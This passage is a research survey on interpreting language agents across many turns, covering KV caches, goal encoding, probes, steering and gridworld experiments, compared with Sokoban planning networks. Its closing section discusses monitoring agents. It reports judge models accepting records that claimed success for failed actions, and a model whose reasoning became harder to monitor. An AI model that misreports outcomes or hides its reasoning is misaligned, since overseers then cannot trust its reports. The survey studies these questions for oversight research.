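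None of these planning studies tests whether reasoning models write more when a problem needs it. Dong and colleagues' probes could predict the number of reasoning steps from the prompt, but a model could produce long responses to certain kinds of question whether or not they need them. In Sokoban, cycles tend to start when the plan is poor. A comparable test for a language model would use problems of the same type and length, measure how well a probe can predict the model's final answer before the reasoning starts, and check whether the model writes more when the probe does poorly.

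## Explaining language agents over many steps

A language agent writes many responses in one episode and acts on the world between them. To fix a bug, for example, it might open a file, edit a line and run the tests, choosing each action after reading the result of the last. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model and a *harness*, an ordinary program that builds the prompts, runs the tools and returns their results. Each turn of this loop counts as one step, although the model may run hundreds of times to write a single response.

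### What passes from one turn to the next

In the simplest harness, the prompt keeps everything that has happened. If $c_t$ is the text before turn $t$, $a_t$ the agent's response and $o_t$ the result of its action, then

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t$$

where $\oplus$ joins texts end to end. The world carries information too. An edited file stays edited, and an agent can write a plan to a file and read it back many turns later.

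The model also stores activations. To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, it keeps a *key* $k$ and a *value* $v$ for each earlier token in each attention head. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which both come from the token's activations $h$ through learned matrices:

$$k = W_K h, \qquad v = W_V h$$

Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens, then read those tokens' values.

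| Carrier | Can a person read it? | What removes it | Nearest counterpart in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversation, including tool results | Yes | Cutting or summarising the prompt | None |
| Files, web pages and other parts of the world | Usually | Later changes | The board |
| Stored keys and values | Only with probes or similar tools | Removing the tokens they belong to | The hidden state |

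The last comparison is loose, because the full text determines the keys and values, while the Sokoban board doesn't determine the hidden state, as the pacing cycles show. If a harness deleted all the keys and values, the model would compute the same ones again from the same text, apart from rounding errors.

The stored activations can still contain conclusions that the text doesn't state. While reading a file, a model might infer that a test will fail without writing this down, and later tokens could use that result. The conclusion remains available while the text stays in the prompt, but it is lost if the harness replaces the text with a summary that omits it.

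In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such hidden information can matter. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short note after each one. In the training data, a block averaged about 1,150 tokens and a note about 194. Once the model has written a note, it can no longer read the block, but it keeps the note's keys and values, which it computed while the block was still visible. When the researchers recomputed the keys and values without the block, accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell by 15 percentage points, although the notes contained the same words. Probes of the original keys and values could also recover information that was in the block but not in the note.

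Part of the loss may instead have occurred because the models had trained with the richer keys and values, so the recomputed ones were unfamiliar. A model trained to continue from bare text might learn to write fuller notes. The experiment also tested mathematical reasoning, not tool use. Even so, it shows that two copies of a model with the same visible text can behave differently if one computed its activations when more text was visible.

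Summaries also lose information that was plainly in the text. *KV-LTM* (2026) cites a test with 50 conversations of 50 turns, where each conversation contained four planted facts. Summarising preserved only 14% of the facts exactly, while a method based on exact quotations preserved 93%. The figures come from a single-author preprint that compares the author's own methods, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. A summary of the instruction "use type hints everywhere", for example, may drop "everywhere". Losing that one word can affect every later turn, and someone explaining those turns would need to know that the harness had removed it.

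### Rereading a goal instead of carrying it

The Sokoban network's hidden state has a fixed size, 19,200 numbers on a 10 × 10 board, and completed pushes disappear from it. In a transformer, the activations at earlier tokens don't change, so a plan from turn 3 is unchanged at turn 40 and still includes the steps the agent has already carried out. The model therefore has to determine which steps remain.

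In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied how a model does this within one response. The prompt described two to four subtasks in order, such as checking a list for palindromes, and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote a program to carry them out. They found 122 attention heads whose output encodes the next subtask. When they inserted this output into the model as it continued an unfinished program in a different programming language, the model carried out the same subtask there in up to 96% of cases.

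The encoding persisted while the model wrote the code for a subtask, often for more than 30 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model can't pass the encoding along from token to token, because each pass uses up a layer. The goal becomes readable only after layer 40 of 64, which leaves room for at most 24 passes. They propose that the model instead keeps rereading the task description and comparing it with the code written so far.

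The layer count rules out only a relay in which each token gets the goal from the one before. A later token could still read the goal directly from the token where the model first formed it, much as Gemma-3-27B reads a rhyme from the line break. The interventions are better evidence that the model rereads the task description. The researchers took a broader set of 250 heads and replaced the task description's keys and values with those from a prompt that had a different subtask left. The model then carried out that subtask about 94% of the time.

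They also tested how the model tracks its progress by replacing the heads' queries, which determine what a head looks for, with queries from a run that had completed one more subtask. The model skipped the corresponding subtask in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% when the researchers edited random heads. The evidence that the model rereads its instructions is therefore strong, but the researchers have only partly explained how it knows what it has finished.

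If language agents work the same way over many turns, researchers may not find a plan carried from step to step like the one in Sokoban. They would then have to explain why rereading the same instructions keeps producing compatible actions. These experiments don't test whether agents work this way over many turns, because the model wrote its programs without running any tools.

### A web agent that invents buttons

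*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies one kind of mistake in a real agent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carried out tasks on live websites, with at most ten actions per task. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of available actions in the prompt. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it named something that wasn't on the list. On a car dealer's website, for instance, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist when it could have clicked "Shop".

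A probe could often predict the mistake before the model had written anything. At the end of the prompt, it reached an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 would be chance. Steering along the direction of another probe, at a point just before the model names the page element, corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If these rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall to

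$$0.326 \times 0.15 + 0.674 \times 0.07 \approx 0.096$$

or from about a third to about a tenth. Over ten independent steps, an agent with that error rate would still have a 64% chance of inventing at least one action. And these scores show only whether an action was on the list, not whether it helped to complete the task.

Aghzal and colleagues describe their explanation as partial. The probe's direction depended on the prompt's format, and steering lost much of its effect when they changed the action list from a structured data format to a numbered list. They also looked for the parts of the model responsible for the mistakes, but adjusting selected attention heads and feed-forward layers corrected at most 8.9% of the mistakes.

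The model also got its information from different places at different steps. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same page element before, so when the researchers corrupted the action list, it could still copy the element's name from the record of its earlier actions. The harness keeps at most the last three steps in the prompt, so this is a clear case of written context carrying information from one turn to the next.

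Activation patching was difficult because it requires two runs that differ in only one respect. The researchers tried to create such pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but this produced an invented action in only 38% of cases. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs just 28% of the time, and the pages had become quite different. Whole episodes are therefore hard to compare, but researchers can still save the exact prompt from any step and run experiments on it. The researchers did this for one decision at a time. They predicted and often changed the decision, but didn't explain how the model reached it or how it affected the rest of the task.

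### Trends across a trajectory

Other studies follow agents for longer but explain less about each action. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, examined how models use their layers during research, programming and spreadsheet tasks. They skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers. If $C_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the activations, and $\tilde C_l$ is what it adds when the model skips layer $s$ from position $p$ onwards, their measure is

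$$E(s,l) = \max_p \frac{\lVert C_l - \tilde C_l \rVert}{\lVert C_l \rVert}$$

In a programming task that Cui and Luo show in detail, skipping a layer at the first turn had mostly local effects. By the fourth turn, it affected many more of the later layers. They found the same pattern in other tasks and in two families of models. In later turns, layers also more often opposed the existing activations instead of reinforcing them, which they interpret as the model correcting its internal state.

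They conclude that agents use more and deeper layers as their reasoning becomes more complex. But the prompt also gets longer at every turn, and the measure takes the largest effect at any position. A longer text has more positions, so the maximum could rise even if the effect at a typical position stayed the same. For example, if each position independently had a 1% chance of showing a large effect, at least one would do so in 63% of texts with 100 positions and in nearly all texts with 1,000. Comparing the agent's later turns with equally long texts that require no action would separate the two explanations. Either way, the study describes a trend over turns and doesn't explain why an agent took any particular action.

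Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, tested whether a coding agent's activations contain information about later versions of its program. They recorded 22,714 attempts by two models to solve 1,231 programming tasks, with a median of 52 steps per attempt. Linear probes on the models' activations predicted whether the current program passed its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. Other probes predicted properties of the program at later steps better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead.

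Silva and colleagues compare this to the look-ahead found in chess and Sokoban, but the evidence here is much weaker. The median attempt contained only two edits, and a program's properties don't change until the next edit. A probe could therefore predict the program's state in 25 steps by reading its present state. It could also predict success by detecting that a task is easy, since the agent would probably solve an easy task whatever it was planning. The researchers tested their probes on tasks that were not in the training data, but a probe could still detect which of those tasks were easy.

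*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses the problem of difficulty by scoring probes on how well they distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. It trains the probes on an agent's activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Answering Silva and colleagues' question would also require restricting the test to cases where a later edit changes the program's state. Even a probe that passed both tests would show only that the model had information about whether its work would succeed, not which edits it intended to make.

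Researchers who have tried to steer agents over several steps have also mainly targeted success. In *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), linear probes on Llama2-7B distinguish successful from unsuccessful steps in two simulated environments, ScienceWorld and AlfWorld. In preliminary experiments, steering the model towards the "success" direction improved its accuracy. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) reports a similar separation between activations for success and failure in Qwen3-4B. Such a direction may help detect when an agent has gone wrong. But it is closer to the Sokoban network's estimate of future reward than to its path channels, because it indicates how well the task is going and not what the agent will do next.

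### Language models in gridworlds

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the Sokoban ones. GPT-OSS-20B chose one move at a time on text grids with walls and a goal, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. It could see the whole grid. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest.

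The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason. A small neural network identified the contents of about 70% of squares, while a linear probe reached only 39% on the grids where the network did best. The reconstructed maps showed roughly where the agent and goal were but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests the model sometimes acts sensibly on a mistaken map. Some matches may be coincidental, though, because a grid often has more than one optimal move.

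Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. The table shows how often its predictions were all correct up to a given move.

| Number of moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

A probe can easily beat random guessing, because routes often continue in the same direction and the goal's rough location is enough to predict several moves. Training the same probe on the grid itself, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, would show how much the model contributed to the probe's accuracy.

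After the model reasoned, its activations contained more information about the next move but less about the map and the later moves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus to the immediate choice. The longer plan may also have moved into the written reasoning, where the model can access it when processing later tokens. The probes covered only the last few tokens, so they would not have detected it.

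Patching experiments didn't establish that the model uses the information the probes decode. Replacing activations in a single layer at the probed tokens didn't change the model's moves. The researchers could change them only by replacing activations in all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Replacing them at the grid tokens is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer is close to replacing the decision. The study finds traces of a short plan but doesn't explain how the agent follows a whole route.

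Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with a language model that plays Sokoban. *SokoBench* (2026) gives language models Sokoban boards as text and requires a sequence of moves as the answer, so a suitable task already exists. Such an experiment would be a useful middle case, because researchers could give a language model and the DRC identical boards and look for the same information about future pushes in both.

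### How much longer real tasks are

The Sokoban evaluations ended an episode after 120 steps. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This means the model could complete about half the tasks that take skilled people that long. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it's unclear how much further the newest models can go.

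Hours of human work don't translate directly into steps. The coding agents that Silva and colleagues studied took a median of 52 steps per attempt, well within the Sokoban limit, but their attempts contained a median of 36,000 tokens. One of their steps can include a long tool result and a paragraph of reasoning, whereas a Sokoban step is a single move. For tasks of this size, the amount of content in each step may be a bigger obstacle than the number of steps.

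When agents work for much longer, errors in explaining each step accumulate. Over 1,000 turns, even a very accurate single-step explanation would rarely predict the whole sequence. For such a task, a better aim than exact prediction is to know whether the agent is still pursuing the same goal at turn 900, even if nobody could predict which file it would open next.

### Will the approach carry over?

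One reason for optimism is that a language agent runs in much the same loop as a Sokoban agent. Aghzal and colleagues describe it with nearly the same three equations, and its weights also stay fixed throughout the episode. If a model represents its goal in the same way at every turn, researchers could find that representation once and then track it, without explaining every word the agent writes. Sen Sharma and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this, since the same attention heads encoded many different subtasks in two programming languages. Silva and colleagues' probes also worked on a second set of programming tasks without retraining.

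Aghzal and colleagues are doubtful, although they want researchers to develop methods for agents. A language agent's actions are open-ended, and each one changes the text the model processes next, so a probe trained on early turns may fail on later ones. They cite a 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues, which found that linear representations can change dramatically over a conversation. Aghzal and colleagues' own steering also failed after a small change in format, and many agents encounter more variation than that within a single task.

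An agent that sees only part of its environment also has to keep track of what it has seen, such as which files it has read in a large codebase. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), language models had to find a hidden reward on a 5 × 5 grid. They often searched the same places again, even when instructed to use their record of visited squares, while a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning eventually solved the task. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows that a model doesn't always use the information in its prompt, so researchers can't infer an agent's memory from its transcript alone.

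These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of explanation. The objections make it unlikely that researchers will soon reconstruct a long task from its individual steps, as they partly did in Sokoban, but they don't rule out tracking one stable property, such as the current goal. The disagreement is over whether a single probe can read such a property at both turn 5 and turn 500. Researchers could test this by training a goal probe on early turns, applying it unchanged to later ones, and checking whether edits based on it still redirect the agent.

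Such edits could also show whether a goal is carried by the agent's stored keys and values or by the text and the world. Suppose an edit changes the agent's goal at turn 10. Researchers could let one copy of the agent continue normally and, before turn 11, recompute all of a second copy's keys and values from the text. If both copies pursue the new goal, the text or the world must carry it. If only the first does, the goal depends on the stored keys and values. Recomputing them would be the nearest equivalent of erasing the path channels in Sokoban.

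### Reading the agent's own account

Unlike the Sokoban network, language agents often write down what they intend to do. Reading these plans is far easier than training probes, and it covers every turn. Researchers can also test a written plan much as they would an internal one, by editing it and checking whether the agent acts differently.

However, written reasoning can leave out information that the model has. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent's last action took effect. In some cases the written record claimed success whether or not the action had worked. Linear probes on the models' activations still distinguished successes from failures with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.79, 0.16 to 0.24 higher than the models' own scores. The activations contained evidence of failure that the models' judgements didn't fully reflect. Some of this evidence came from screen descriptions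 that a careful reader could also have checked. The probes don't show why the models favoured the record.

The text may also become less informative as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A model can rely on reasoning that people find hard to follow, so the text could still serve as the agent's memory while losing much of its value as an explanation.

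That is a stronger reason to want internal analysis, but it doesn't make the analysis more capable. No study described here explains a language agent's whole trajectory from its activations, whereas a written plan is at least a claim about all the remaining steps. For now, probes are probably most useful for checking specific statements in the agent's text, such as whether a test has passed or which subtask comes next. When a probe's result contradicts the text, researchers can examine that turn closely and use an intervention to test whether the agent's next action follows the probed representation or the text.
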